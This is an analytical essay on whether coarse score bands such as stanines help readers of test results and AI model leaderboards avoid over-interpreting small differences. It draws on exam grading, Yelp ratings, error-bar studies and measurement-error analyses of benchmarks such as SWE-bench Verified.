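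Emons and colleagues studied how doctors and psychologists use short questionnaires to decide who needs treatment. They asked what share of a group a test would classify correctly in, for instance, at least 90% of repeated administrations. Tests with 15 questions or fewer were this consistent for at most half of a group, even though a single cut divided the scores. Tests with 20 or 40 questions did much better. The same standard is very demanding for stanines, because an inner band has a cut on both sides. Unless the reliability is at least 0.98, nobody in bands 2 to 8 has a 90% chance of landing in the correct band, not even someone in the middle of it.

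A report could state the uncertainty next to the band. For tests with only three to five levels, Colton, Gao and colleagues (1997) suggest in *Reliability Issues With Performance Assessments* giving the chances that a person truly belongs at the reported level, above it or below it, because standard errors are hard to interpret on such short scales. For someone with a stanine of 6 on a test with a reliability of 0.90, there would be about a 55% chance that 6 is the right band, a 17% chance that the right band is higher and a 28% chance that it is lower. A lower band is more likely than a higher one because people who score above average have, on average, had some good luck. Buyers would probably treat an AI model's 6 with more care if they read that it had a 45% chance of belonging in another band, though the report would no longer be a single digit.

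### Ignoring differences of less than two stanines

A simple remedy would be to treat two results as equal unless they are at least two stanines apart. On a test with a reliability of 0.90, two people with identical true scores get different stanines 57% of the time but differ by two or more only 10% of the time, as the table shows, so readers who followed this rule would make far fewer false distinctions.

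The rule also misses many real differences. Two people whose true scores are half a standard deviation (one stanine) apart would appear two or more stanines apart in the right direction only about 30% of the time, and people a whole standard deviation apart would do so about 70% of the time. These misses are mostly due to the test rather than the bands, since a conventional significance test on the exact scores would detect the same differences only about 20% and 60% of the time, though it would also produce half as many false alarms.

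No fixed number of stanines is right for every test, however. The rule gives the conventional 5% rate of false alarms when reliability is about 0.94. At 0.75, it would give false alarms for 28% of equally able pairs. On a very precise test, it would be far too cautious. In the mixed group of AI models described earlier, a stanine was 5 percentage points wide, so two models one stanine apart could differ by almost 10 points, or nearly 100 questions out of 1,000. A reader following the rule would have to ignore that gap, although 4 points would have been enough for statistical significance.

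The rule is also inconsistent within one test, because it starts from rounded scores. People with stanines of 5 and 7 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations apart, while people with a 5 and a 6 can be up to 1.0 apart. A reader who follows the rule can therefore treat a gap of 0.6 as real and dismiss one of 0.9. A threshold on the exact scores, set in standard errors, avoids both problems, but it doesn't use the stanines.

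### The GRE moves from 61 points to 41

The Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) is a test that many American universities use to select graduate students. In August 2011 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, changed its score scale, partly to discourage people from reading too much into small differences. Verbal and quantitative scores had run from 200 to 800 in steps of 10. The new scale runs from 130 to 170 in steps of 1, which reduced the number of possible scores from 61 to 41.

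ETS told universities in its brochure *The New Score Scale* that one-point steps would produce scores that "do not exaggerate small performance differences". David Payne, an ETS spokesman, said the company wanted to stop graduate programmes from seeing a 10-point step as a big difference between applicants, according to Rethinking Admissions' *GRE to Undergo Overhaul*. Thorndike made almost exactly the same argument for stanines, which have fewer than a quarter as many points as the new GRE scale.

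Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, give other reasons for replacing the old scale. ETS had set that scale in 1952 with 2,095 final-year students at 11 colleges, and fixed their average at 500 on both parts of the test. The people who took the test had since changed so much that the averages had drifted apart. Someone with 500 on both parts might have thought both results were average, when the verbal score was above average and the quantitative one below. Slightly more than 30% of test-takers now came from outside the United States, many of them scientists and engineers, and quantitative scores had piled up between 760 and 800. The test also had new kinds of question, and professional standards advise against keeping an old scale for a revised test.

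Wendler and Bridgeman recommend at least one question for every point on the scale, because more points than that "may suggest more precision than is justified". They list seven goals that guided the choice of the new scale, which concern matters such as the average score, gaps at the top of the scale and an even level of error throughout. Discouraging people from interpreting small differences is not one of the goals.

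The old scale may not have been too fine. Its 61 possible scores require a reliability of 0.98 by the Iowa rule, but only 0.91 by Kelley's. The new scale's 41 possible scores require 0.95 by the Iowa rule and 0.81 by Kelley's. The new scale was also not much coarser. If the two scales covered the same range of ability, one new point would be worth 15 old points, or one and a half steps on the old scale. The more noticeable change was that applicants one step apart now differed by 1 point instead of 10.

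ETS therefore changed both the number of steps and the size of the numbers, and any effect on admissions staff could have come from either. The brochure appeared before the new test, so its claim that people would be less likely to treat small differences as meaningful was only a prediction. It also promised universities "more differentiation among candidates' scores", which is hard to reconcile with having a third fewer possible scores. The case is good evidence that a major testing company took over-interpretation seriously, but not that a coarser scale solved the problem.

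The change made it harder to compare results over time. GRE scores remain valid for five years, so universities received applications with scores on both scales. ETS had to publish conversion tables and print estimated new scores next to the old ones. An AI leaderboard that switched to bands would face a similar problem with its older results unless it kept the exact scores.

### How often English exam grades are right

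England's school exams provide large-scale evidence about misclassification. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and their main result is a grade, not a mark. GCSE grades now run from 9 down to 1 and look much like stanines, although exam boards do not award them to fixed percentages of pupils. A pupil one mark below a boundary gets the lower grade, and colleges and employers usually see only the grade.

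Ofqual, the exam regulator, uses "seed" answers to check how consistently examiners mark, as described in its *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The exam boards then mix these into the ordinary examiners' work, typically at a rate of about 5%, and the examiners mark them without knowing which they are. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reported that examiners had a 95% chance of matching the definitive mark on a physics question, but only 50% on an English one.

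In its 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics*, Ofqual estimated the probability that a pupil's grade for a whole subject would be the definitive one, covering 14 subjects. FE News puts it at about 0.96 for mathematics and 0.65 for geography. Ofqual's summary, *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, says the figures were generally higher for whole qualifications than for separate papers. That makes sense, because a harsh mark on one paper can offset a generous one on another. Consistency neither improved nor worsened between 2013 and 2017.

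Examiners can usually agree whether a calculation in mathematics is right, but they may disagree about the quality of an explanation in geography. Pupils in both subjects receive coarse grades, which, like stanines, hide this disagreement without removing it. Pupils well inside a grade don't notice it, but those near a boundary can lose a whole grade because of it.

The figures caused a long public argument. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI, averaged them across subjects and concluded that about 200,000 of 811,776 A level grades were wrong, along with more than 1.3 million of 5,470,076 GCSE grades. Tes' *Need to know* (2018) described headlines that put the share of wrong grades as high as 40%. Ofqual later maintained, in reply to a parliamentary question, that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in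 other countries.

"Wrong" is too strong a word for most of these cases. The definitive mark is a senior examiner's judgement, and another competent examiner can reasonably give the same essay a mark or two more or less. FE News describes a pupil with a mark of 65 and a grade B. A review would find no error and confirm the B, even though other examiners might properly have given the same work an A. So the estimate of one in four is best understood as the chance that a senior examiner would have awarded a different grade, though the difference still matters to a pupil who needed the A for a university place.

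Reviews of marking have produced even more alarming but less informative numbers. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found errors in 198,880 of the 513,045 exam components they checked after the summer of 2025, or 38.8%. But schools choose which results to challenge, and they have most reason to challenge marks that look surprisingly low. At GCSE, according to Tes (2025), they challenged only 2.7% of component marks, and the errors found amounted to about 1% of all marks. Many corrections would also have left the grade unchanged, because the new mark was still within the same grade boundaries.

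Ofqual's estimates probably err in the opposite direction, making grades look more dependable than they are. In a separate Ofqual study, examiners marked 100 complete scripts, and their marks varied a little more than the seed answers had suggested. More importantly, the estimates count only disagreement between examiners marking the same answers to the same questions. A pupil who sat a different paper on another day would have had different luck with the topics. On a test with a reliability of 0.90, counting error from all sources, only about 54% of people land in the stanine where their true score belongs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 65% for geography, which leaves out the luck of the questions.

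## Whether readers draw fewer false conclusions from bands

Stanines put many people in the wrong band, but they could still be better than exact scores if people who read exact scores make worse mistakes. Experiments on job applicants and shoppers suggest that bands make people ignore small differences within a band. But people also exaggerate small differences between scores in neighbouring bands, and restaurant ratings show how much this can matter outside the laboratory.

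### Two kinds of mistake

Readers over-interpret scores if they conclude that one model is better when the evidence does not support it, but they can also miss a difference that the evidence does support. A report that gave every model a 5 would prevent the first mistake but hide every real difference.

The next table shows how often imaginary readers who follow simple rules make each mistake, again assuming a reliability of 0.90 and normally distributed errors. An "equal pair" has identical true scores, and an "unequal pair" has true scores half a standard deviation apart.

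| What the reader treats as a real difference | Equal pair: names a winner | Unequal pair: names the right winner | Unequal pair: names the wrong winner | Unequal pair: calls them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap in exact scores | nearly 100% | 87% | 13% | almost never |
| Any gap in stanines | 57% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| A gap of two or more stanines | 10% | 30% | under 1% | 70% |
| A statistically significant gap in exact scores | 5% | 20% | under 1% | 80% |

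A reader who treats every visible difference as real would make far fewer false distinctions with stanines than with exact scores, but would miss a quarter of the real differences.

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, used a points system to weigh these mistakes when grading 97 large US employers by their bias against job applicants with distinctively Black names. Ranking two employers in the wrong order loses 1 point, ranking them in the right order gains λ points, and calling them equal scores 0. If p is the probability that the first employer is more biased, ranking it as more biased scores λp − (1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than 1/(1 + λ). Kline and colleagues chose a λ of 0.25, so they would rank one employer above another only if they were at least 80% sure of the order.

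The same rule works for AI models. Model A scored one point more than model B on 1,000 questions, a lead of 0.76 standard errors. If each model was equally likely to be better beforehand, there is about a 78% chance that A is better, so with a λ of 0.25, calling them equal is slightly better than picking A. For the unequal pairs in the table, a reader who treats every gap as real would earn 0.09 points per pair from exact scores and about 0.12 from stanines.

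With a λ of 1, exact scores would beat bands by 0.74 to about 0.65. That value suits a buyer who must choose between two models at the same price, because the higher score is the better bet however small the gap. A buyer deciding whether to pay extra for A, or take the trouble to switch from B, has more to lose from a false distinction.

These calculations favour stanines because they count only whether a reader names a winner, not how confident the reader is. If people see a one-band gap as larger than the small score difference behind it, stanines could lead them to draw fewer false conclusions but make them surer of the ones they still draw.

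### Small differences across a boundary

Rothbart, Davis-Stitt and Hill (1997), in *Effects of Arbitrarily Placed Category Boundaries on Similarity Judgments*, tested this with something close to a leaderboard. Participants saw job applicants' overall scores, divided into three categories labelled Ideal, Acceptable and Marginal, and rated how similar pairs of applicants were. The researchers described the boundaries as arbitrary and moved them between conditions, so that the same two applicants shared a category in only some of them. Participants rated the two as more similar when they shared a category, whether each participant saw one set of boundaries or both.

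In a third experiment, participants judged film actors on a percentile scale of political liberalism, with or without categories. Compared with those who saw no categories, participants who saw them thought that actors in the same category were more alike and that actors in different categories were less alike. Two actors who were far apart within one category could even seem more similar than two who were closer together but in different categories.

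Thorndike hoped for the first of these effects, and people who see two results in the same band do pay less attention to the gap between them. The second effect works against his aim. If stanines also produce it, two models 0.4 standard deviations apart within a band in the middle of the scale could seem more alike than two models only 0.1 apart with a cut between them.

Labelling categories seems to affect people's judgments more than marking the boundaries between them. Foroni and Rothbart (2011), in *Category Boundaries and Category Labels*, asked 233 students to rate the similarity of nine drawings of women's bodies, ordered from very thin to very heavy, and to estimate each woman's weight. The students did this twice, and the second time some saw the scale divided into three by tick marks, while others saw the same divisions with a label on each. Tick marks alone had no detectable effect,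 but labels made drawings in the same category seem more alike, even when the students had made up the labels themselves. There was clear evidence that labels also exaggerated differences between categories in the weight estimates, but only weak evidence of this in the similarity ratings.

The effects were somewhat larger when students considered the labels more loaded and the categories more distinct (correlations of about 0.3). A plain 6 and 7 might therefore distort people's judgement less than "average" and "strong" would, which would be a reason for a leaderboard to print the digits alone. However, Foroni and Rothbart did not test digits.

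Printing the exact score next to the band lets readers see how small a gap is, but it may not stop them from reacting to the bands. Wang (2024), in *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes*, found that people who could see the exact values still reacted to the categories. In one of seven experiments, 202 people chose between a yogurt with 10 grams of sugar and 3 grams of fat per 100 grams and one with 8 grams of sugar and 5 grams of fat. With no categories, 36% chose the yogurt with less fat. Other participants saw the same numbers shaded dark or light blue, depending on whether they were above a stated cut-off. The share choosing the yogurt with less fat was 64% when the cut-offs separated only the fat values, and 19% when they separated only the sugar values.

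Knowing that the cut-offs were arbitrary helped only a little. Wang asked 402 people to choose between two air conditioners, one quieter and the other using less electricity. Half of the participants first picked letters that supposedly set the cut-offs at random. Of these, 59% or 12% chose the more efficient model, depending on which attribute the cut-offs used to separate the two models. Among those who did not know where the cut-offs came from, the figures were 65% and 2%.

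Most of these choices had no right answer, because a person may reasonably care more about fat than about sugar. A lottery experiment with 208 people came closer to having a right answer, because one game paid more on average. The first game offered a 16% chance of winning 50 cents, worth 8 cents on average, and the second a 26% chance of winning 25 cents, worth 6.5 cents. Participants could see the chances and prizes, played the game they chose and kept any winnings. When Wang's cut-offs labelled the two prizes "high" and "low" but gave both chances the same label, 72% chose the first game. When the cut-offs gave the chances different labels and the prizes the same one, only 41% did. So the labels led many people to choose the game with the lower average payout.

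Another of Wang's experiments resembles a leaderboard more closely, because the options differed on only one number. In it, 300 people saw a menu of five cupcakes ranging from 110 to 190 calories. The bakery marked each cupcake green or red, using a cut-off of either 140 or 160 calories, and participants knew that another bakery used the other cut-off. They rated how likely they were to buy the 150-calorie cupcake at 4.95 out of 7 when it was green and 4.24 when it was red.

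These experiments used two categories, and most of them offered close choices, where a small influence could change the result. On a nine-point scale, people may realise that a 6 and a 7 are close, whereas "high" and "low" sound like opposites. The size of Wang's effects is therefore a poor guide to stanines, but their direction is more informative because it was the same for colours, words and real money.

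Readers may group models into bands of their own when a leaderboard gives only exact ranks. Isaac and Schindler (2014), in *The Top-Ten Effect*, found in six studies that people mentally divide long ranked lists into groups and exaggerate the difference between neighbours on either side of a boundary. These boundaries tend to fall at round numbers, so the step from 10th to 11th place seems larger than the step from 9th to 10th.

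The length of the list also matters. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* reports ten experiments in which people thought more highly of an item when it appeared on a longer ranked list, but saw less difference between the items on it. The length of a 200-model leaderboard could therefore discourage some over-interpretation.

### Restaurants just above and below a half-star

The review website Yelp provides evidence from people spending their own money. It displays the average of customers' ratings of a restaurant, on a scale from 1 to 5, rounded to the nearest half-star. A restaurant averaging 3.74 gets 3.5 stars, and one averaging 3.76 gets 4.

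Economists can use this rounding to isolate the effect of the stars. Restaurants with higher ratings are usually busier, but that may be because their food is better. Restaurants with averages just below and just above 3.75 should be almost equally good, so if business jumps at that point, the displayed stars are the likely cause. In a regression-discontinuity design, researchers estimate how business changes with the average rating on each side of the cut-off, then measure the gap between the two trends at the cut-off.

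Anderson and Magruder used this design in *Learning from the Crowd* to study how often restaurants had no tables left to reserve. An extra half-star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49%. The study covered 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area and 148,000 reviews, according to Yang (2012) in *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants*. Going from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13% to 34%.

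The method would fail if owners just below a cut-off had posted fake reviews to get over it, because the restaurants on the two sides would no longer be comparable. Anderson and Magruder checked for this, and Anderson told Yang that such manipulation seemed to be under control. AI developers would have a similar incentive to raise a model's score into the next stanine.

*Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* used the same rounding to study restaurants' income and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants, and ratings made no difference to chains. Anderson and Magruder similarly found no statistically significant effect for restaurants that also appeared in popular guidebooks or newspaper rankings. People seem to rely on the stars when they know little else about a restaurant. By the same logic, stanines would most influence buyers who had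 not tried the models.

The diners behaved reasonably. Someone who sees only 3.5 stars and 4 stars cannot know that the averages are 3.74 and 3.76, and restaurants with those ratings usually differ by about half a star. Rounding caused the error, and it could mislead readers of stanines in the same way, since they would not see the underlying scores either. Wang's participants made a different mistake, letting the categories sway them even though they had the exact values.

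Rounding also hides real differences, such as the one between averages of 3.26 and 3.74, which both become 3.5 stars. If diners who saw exact averages responded in proportion to the gap, at 19 percentage points per half-star, a gap of 0.02 would change the chance of selling out by less than 1 point. With rounding, the same gap changes it by 19 points when it crosses a cut-off. A gap of 0.48 would change it by about 18 points if diners saw exact averages, but has no effect when both restaurants round to the same rating. On that assumption, rounding makes diners overreact to some small differences and ignore some larger ones. The Yelp studies cannot confirm this because they had no comparison group of diners who saw exact averages.

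### Scores with error bars

The main alternative to bands is to print the exact score with an error bar, a line showing the range in which the true score probably lies. This gives readers the information that stanines leave out, but only if they understand error bars.

Parents can learn a good deal from an error bar with a short explanation. In *Evaluating Parent Comprehension of Measurement Error Information Presented in Score Reports*, Kannan, Zapata-Rivera and Bryant (2021) randomly assigned 196 parents of American schoolchildren to three versions of a report about a fictional pupil. One version had no error bar, one had an error bar with a brief note, and one had an error bar with a detailed note. The parents answered seven questions about how far the pupil's score could be trusted, such as whether he would get the same score every time he took the test.

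| Version of the report | Correct answers out of 7 | Explanations that showed a clear understanding |
|---|---|---|
| No error bar | 3.2 | about 12% |
| Error bar and brief note | 4.8 | about 53% |
| Error bar and detailed note | 5.2 | about 61% |

Most of the questions were true-or-false, so the parents without an error bar did about as well as they would have by guessing. All three groups got nearly all of the nine factual questions right, so careless reading was not the problem. Parents who saw the detailed note did not do significantly better than those who saw the brief one. Since no group saw an error bar without a note, the experiment does not show whether the error bar or the note made the difference.

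The result is also relevant to bands because all three versions showed Michael's score on a scale divided into three performance levels and named the level he had reached. Even the parents without an error bar saw a coarse category next to the exact score, but they did not learn from the category that the score was uncertain. However, the questions were about one pupil, so the parents did not have to judge whether one child was better than another.

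Other studies are less encouraging. In *Comparing Graphical And Verbal Representations Of Measurement Error In Test Score Reports* (2014), Zwick, Zapata-Rivera and Hegarty gave 148 teachers and 98 psychology students one of four reports that presented measurement error in words or pictures. They found no statistically significant difference between the four. People who were comfortable with statistics tended to understand the reports better and to prefer the more detailed ones. Kannan and colleagues describe a study in which 11 parents discussed sample reports. The parents disliked the error bars. One said they looked like a "star wars fighter", and another wanted to know where the "good test" was so that their child could take that one.

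Experts also misread error bars and confidence intervals. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues sent researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine a graph of two averages with error bars, and asked them to move the averages until they were just far enough apart to be significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions. They often failed to distinguish bars that show a 95% confidence interval from bars that show one standard error, which are only about half as long. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) cite a later study in which researchers agreed, on average, with more than three of six false statements about confidence intervals.

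Many of the respondents also overlooked whether the two averages were independent. This mistake matters especially for AI benchmarks, where models usually answer the same questions. Suppose B had scored 75% instead of 77% and still disagreed with A on 174 of the 1,000 questions. The 3-point gap would have a standard error of 1.3 points and be statistically significant. But the 95% intervals, from 75.4% to 80.6% for A and from 72.3% to 77.7% for B, would overlap, so a reader might conclude that the models cannot be separated. The error bars would prevent over-interpretation but cause the reader to miss a difference. A leaderboard could avoid that by reporting an interval for the gap itself, although it would need one for every pair of models that readers might want to compare.

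A different type of chart may help. In *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error*, 230 clinicians received test results in one of five formats, including plain text, an error bar and a quantile dot plot. A quantile dot plot shows the likely values as a small number of dots, each standing for an equal chance, so readers can count dots instead of interpreting a line. The dot plot significantly improved the accuracy of the clinicians' assessments. According to Kannan and colleagues' summary, Correll and Gleicher found that people without technical training could take a margin of error into account but tended to misread error bars drawn on a bar chart.

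Bands could also be shown with error bars. According to Kannan and colleagues, Hopster-den Otter and others found that teachers asked for more information about a pupil when the error bar crossed the line between two levels. That is a sensible reaction to an uncertain classification, and a stanine alone would not prompt it. An error bar that crosses the line between two bands could similarly warn a buyer that an AI model's band is uncertain.

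The evidence for error bars is therefore mixed, but more direct than the evidence for stanines. Kannan and colleagues tested whether readers understood that a score was uncertain, and found a large improvement. The experiments on categories measured similarity and preference, and no participant had to decide whether a gap was bigger than chance would explain.

### An experiment on AI scores

Participants in these studies judged job applicants, yogurts, restaurants and pupils. Readers of AI scores may behave differently because they often compare dozens of models and already have opinions about the companies that make them. A fairly cheap experiment could settle this if its designers knew which model in each pair was really better.

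Researchers could test whether bands reduce false conclusions by running a set of models on a large pool of questions, say 20,000, and treating the results on the whole pool as the truth. They would then draw 1,000 of those questions at random and show readers only the results on that sample. Some pairs of models would differ by at most half a point on the whole pool, and others by at least 3 points. The models would need invented names so that readers could not rely on what they had heard about the real ones.

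Each reader would see all the pairs in one of four formats, chosen at random:

| Format | What a reader might see for models A and B |
|---|---|
| Exact scores | 78.0% and 77.0% |
| Exact scores with 95% intervals | 78.0% (75.4 to 80.6) and 77.0% (74.4 to 79.6) |
| Stanines | 6 and 6, or 7 and 6, depending on where the cuts fall |
| Tiers based on measurement error | Both models in the same tier |

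A tier is a group of models that the data cannot reliably rank, so its width depends on measurement error and not on the spread of the norm group. A fifth group of readers could see both stanines and exact scores, to check whether Wang's results apply to nine bands. All groups should be told how many questions the models answered, because otherwise the readers who see intervals would have an unfair advantage.

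The researchers should vary the band boundaries slightly among the stanine readers, as in the study of job applicants, so that the same two models, with the same scores, share a band for some readers and fall into different bands for others. Comparing these readers would show how much a boundary alone changes people's conclusions. The lists would also need to be equally long, since length affects how different the items seem.

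For each pair, readers would say whether A is better, B is better or the results are too close to call, and then how sure they are. They could also say how much more they would pay for the model they prefer. The researchers would measure over-interpretation as the share of nearly equal pairs in which a reader named a winner, and missed differences as the share of clearly unequal pairs that a reader called too close. They should count wrong choices in unequal pairs separately, because choosing the wrong model is a worse error than calling the pair too close.

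Readers would take more care if their answers affected their pay. Under the prices that Kline and colleagues used, a reader would earn 25 cents for the right order, lose a dollar for the wrong one and get nothing for "too close to call". Readers who wanted to earn as much as possible would name a winner only when at least 80% sure. An upfront bonus would cover any losses.

Some mistakes would come from the format rather than the reader, since nobody can detect a real difference between two models when both are reported as a 6. The researchers could distinguish these from readers' own mistakes by calculating how much a perfect reader would earn with each format. If people earned far less than a perfect reader with intervals, a better explanation might help. If they earned nearly as much as a perfect reader with stanines but still did badly, the bands would be omitting information that readers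 needed.

The experiment would not need to be very large. Detecting a drop in over-interpretation from 50% to 40% takes about 385 readers per format if each judges one pair, or fewer if each judges several. The choice of participants matters more than their number. They should include people who buy AI systems or write rules for them. The analysis should separate readers who are comfortable with statistics from those who are not, because Zwick and colleagues found that the two groups read score reports differently.

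The test would support Thorndike's argument if readers of stanines earned more than readers of exact scores across all the pairs, including those that a cut divides. But if readers of intervals or tiers earned even more, that result would not justify putting stanines on a leaderboard.

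## How unstable the rankings of AI models are

On most of the AI leaderboards that researchers have checked, the data do not show which leading model is best. Larger gaps between scores are more dependable, provided the models took the same test in the same way. Part of the uncertainty is luck, which a longer test would reduce. The rest comes from the test itself, such as how answers are extracted from a model's output or whether the solutions were in its training data. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove this second part.

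### The luck of the tasks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real problems in open-source software. Each entry on its leaderboard combines a language model with an agent, the software that lets the model read files and run code. In February 2026 two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The formula used earlier for models A and B gives that score a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from 75.6% to 82.8%. The entries tied for fifth place scored 76.8%, which is well inside that interval.

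That alone doesn't settle whether the leaders are better, because every entry attempted the same tasks, and the tasks' shared difficulty cancels out of the gap between scores, as it did for models A and B. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) relates the size of this effect to the correlation between the two scores. If each score has a standard error of s and their correlation is ρ, the standard error of the gap is s√(2(1 − ρ)). When s is 1.8 points, that is 2.6 points for uncorrelated scores, 1.8 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 for 0.8.

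The gap between two entries depends only on the tasks that one solved and the other missed. The leaders each solved 396 tasks and the fourth entry solved 387. A leader's advantage of nine could come from 45 tasks that only the leader solved and 36 that only the fourth entry solved, or from 12 and 3. Dividing the lead by the square root of the number of tasks that only one of them solved gives about 1.0 standard error in the first case and 2.3 in the second. The lead could easily be luck in the first case but probably isn't in the second. Because the leaderboard would show the same percentages in both cases, anyone comparing two models needs their results task by task.

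Many tasks add nothing to a comparison of models because every model gets the same result on them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. On 148 of them, every model was right or every model was wrong.

Yang and Chen also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 395 models on 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. Only three of the 394 gaps between neighbours had statistical support, and the median gap was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours are bound to be close in a list this long, so the result does not cast doubt on differences between models a hundred places apart. The large number of questions did not guarantee precision, because the leaderboard gave each benchmark equal weight and the smallest ones therefore contributed most of the noise. In an example with two of the benchmarks, 1,319 mathematics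 questions accounted for 91% of the sampling variance and 14,042 general-knowledge questions for 9%.

A model's score also varies when it attempts the same tasks again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models with two kinds of agent software. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard error of 1.8 points already includes this if each task gets one attempt. But unlike differences in task difficulty, this variation doesn't cancel when two models are compared, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

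### Why the winner's score is too high

A model is more likely to top a leaderboard if it was lucky, so the top score tends to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *SOTA or Luck?*. In their example, two models would solve 50.0% and 50.5% of all possible tasks. On tests of 500 tasks, the worse model wins about 43% of the time. The winning score averages 51.5%, which is 1.2 points above the winners' average true ability of 50.3%. The bias comes from picking the higher score, since each model's score is unbiased on its own. It almost disappears when the models are 10 points apart.

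Xu and colleagues estimate this inflation by resampling, which treats the benchmark's tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks it could have contained. They drew 268 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified's 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some tasks came up more than once and others not at all. They ranked all 173 entries on this sample and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded the same entry's score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the results.

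Xu and colleagues drew fewer than 500 tasks because the gaps between close rivals are partly luck, and full-size samples would give those gaps too much weight. Smaller samples are noisier, so the researchers multiplied the average excess by √(268/500), or 0.73. This reduced an excess of about 1.5 points to an estimated inflation of 1.1 points for first place. Because two entries tied for first, the researchers averaged the estimates for first and second place, which gave 0.9 points, and lowered both scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The third entry lost 0.6 points, which narrowed its gap to the leaders from 0.4 points to 0.1.

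During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of these increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because the 0.9 estimate is for the leaders in February 2026 rather than for each record when it was set. Still, a lead of four tasks is weak evidence that the new record-holder was better than the old one.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. Each time, they chose a winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 points after it. The method did less well on very short tests. The correction reduced the error from 7.8 to 3.2 points on a 50-task part of LiveBench, and it overshot by 1.6 points on the 50 customer-service tasks of Tau2 Airline.

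The correction also reduces the average error much more than the error in any one score. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the average inflation from 1.4 points to 0.2. It cut the typical error in a single winner's score only from 2.0 points to 1.6, because it lowers every winner's score by about the same amount, regardless of how lucky each one was.

### Rank intervals and the top tier

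In the same samples, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third entry came first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues also calculate a rank interval for each entry, which covers at least the middle 80% of its finishing places. The interval runs from 1st to 6th for both leaders, from 1st to 7th for the third entry and from 2nd to 13th for the fourth.

They then group the entries into tiers, working down from the top. An entry joins the current tier if at least one rank would still lie in every member's interval. The intervals of the leaders and the third entry share ranks 1 to 6. Adding the fourth entry leaves ranks 2 to 6, and adding the entries tied for fifth leaves ranks 3 to 6. Rank 6 is in the interval of every entry down to the 13th, but it is not in the 14th entry's interval, so that entry starts the second tier.

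Two entries in the same tier may not be equally good. The leaders' intervals reach down to rank 6 and those of the tier's last members reach up to it, so a direct comparison on the same tasks might still show a difference between them. The 13th and 14th entries are in different tiers even though the evidence may not show which is better, which is the same boundary problem that stanines have.

The next table gives the results for all 14 benchmarks, ordered from the largest top tier to the smallest. The SWE benchmarks contain software problems and the Tau2 ones contain customer-service conversations. In AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, a language model grades the answers. The last column shows how many points the correction for the winner's curse takes off the top score.

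| Benchmark | Models in top tier | Tiers | Tasks | Top score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench Instructions | 19 of 81 | 5 | 50 | 86.8% | 3.9 |
| SWE Verified | 13 of 173 | 15 | 500 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| SWE Multilingual | 9 of 14 | 4 | 300 | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| SWE Bash-only | 6 of 41 | 10 | 500 | 76.8% | 1.1 |
| SWE Multimodal | 5 of 12 | 3 | 510 | 36.5% | 0.6 |
| Tau2 Airline | 5 of 7 | 2 | 50 | 69.0% | 3.1 |
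| Tau2 Retail | 5 of 7 | 2 | 114 | 84.2% | 2.2 |
| SWE Pro | 4 of 14 | 6 | 395 | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| LiveBench Language | 4 of 81 | 7 | 140 | 69.8% | 1.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 3 of 208 | 21 | 805 | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| WildBench v2 | 2 of 63 | 15 | 988 | 79.8% | 0.1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 2 of 81 | 8 | 128 | 86.7% | 1.1 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 1 of 7 | 6 | 114 | 98.2% | 0.2 |
| LiveBench pooled | 1 of 81 | 9 | 318 | 77.6% | 0.1 |

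Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the top tier. The number of tiers ranges from 2 to 21, so nine fixed bands would be too fine for some of these leaderboards and too coarse for others. The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks needed the largest corrections, of 3 to 4 points.

The size of the top tier depends heavily on choices that have no single right answer. On SWE-bench Verified, widening the rank intervals from 80% to 90, 95 and 99% enlarges the tier from 13 entries to 15, 24 and 29. All 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, and an entry that does well on one task from a project may also do well on the others. When Xu and colleagues allowed for this correlation, the top tier shrank to 4 entries. They treat that calculation as a stress test, because 12 projects are too few for a reliable estimate. Their finding that the winner's score is about a point too high hardly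 changed, so it is firmer than the count of 13.

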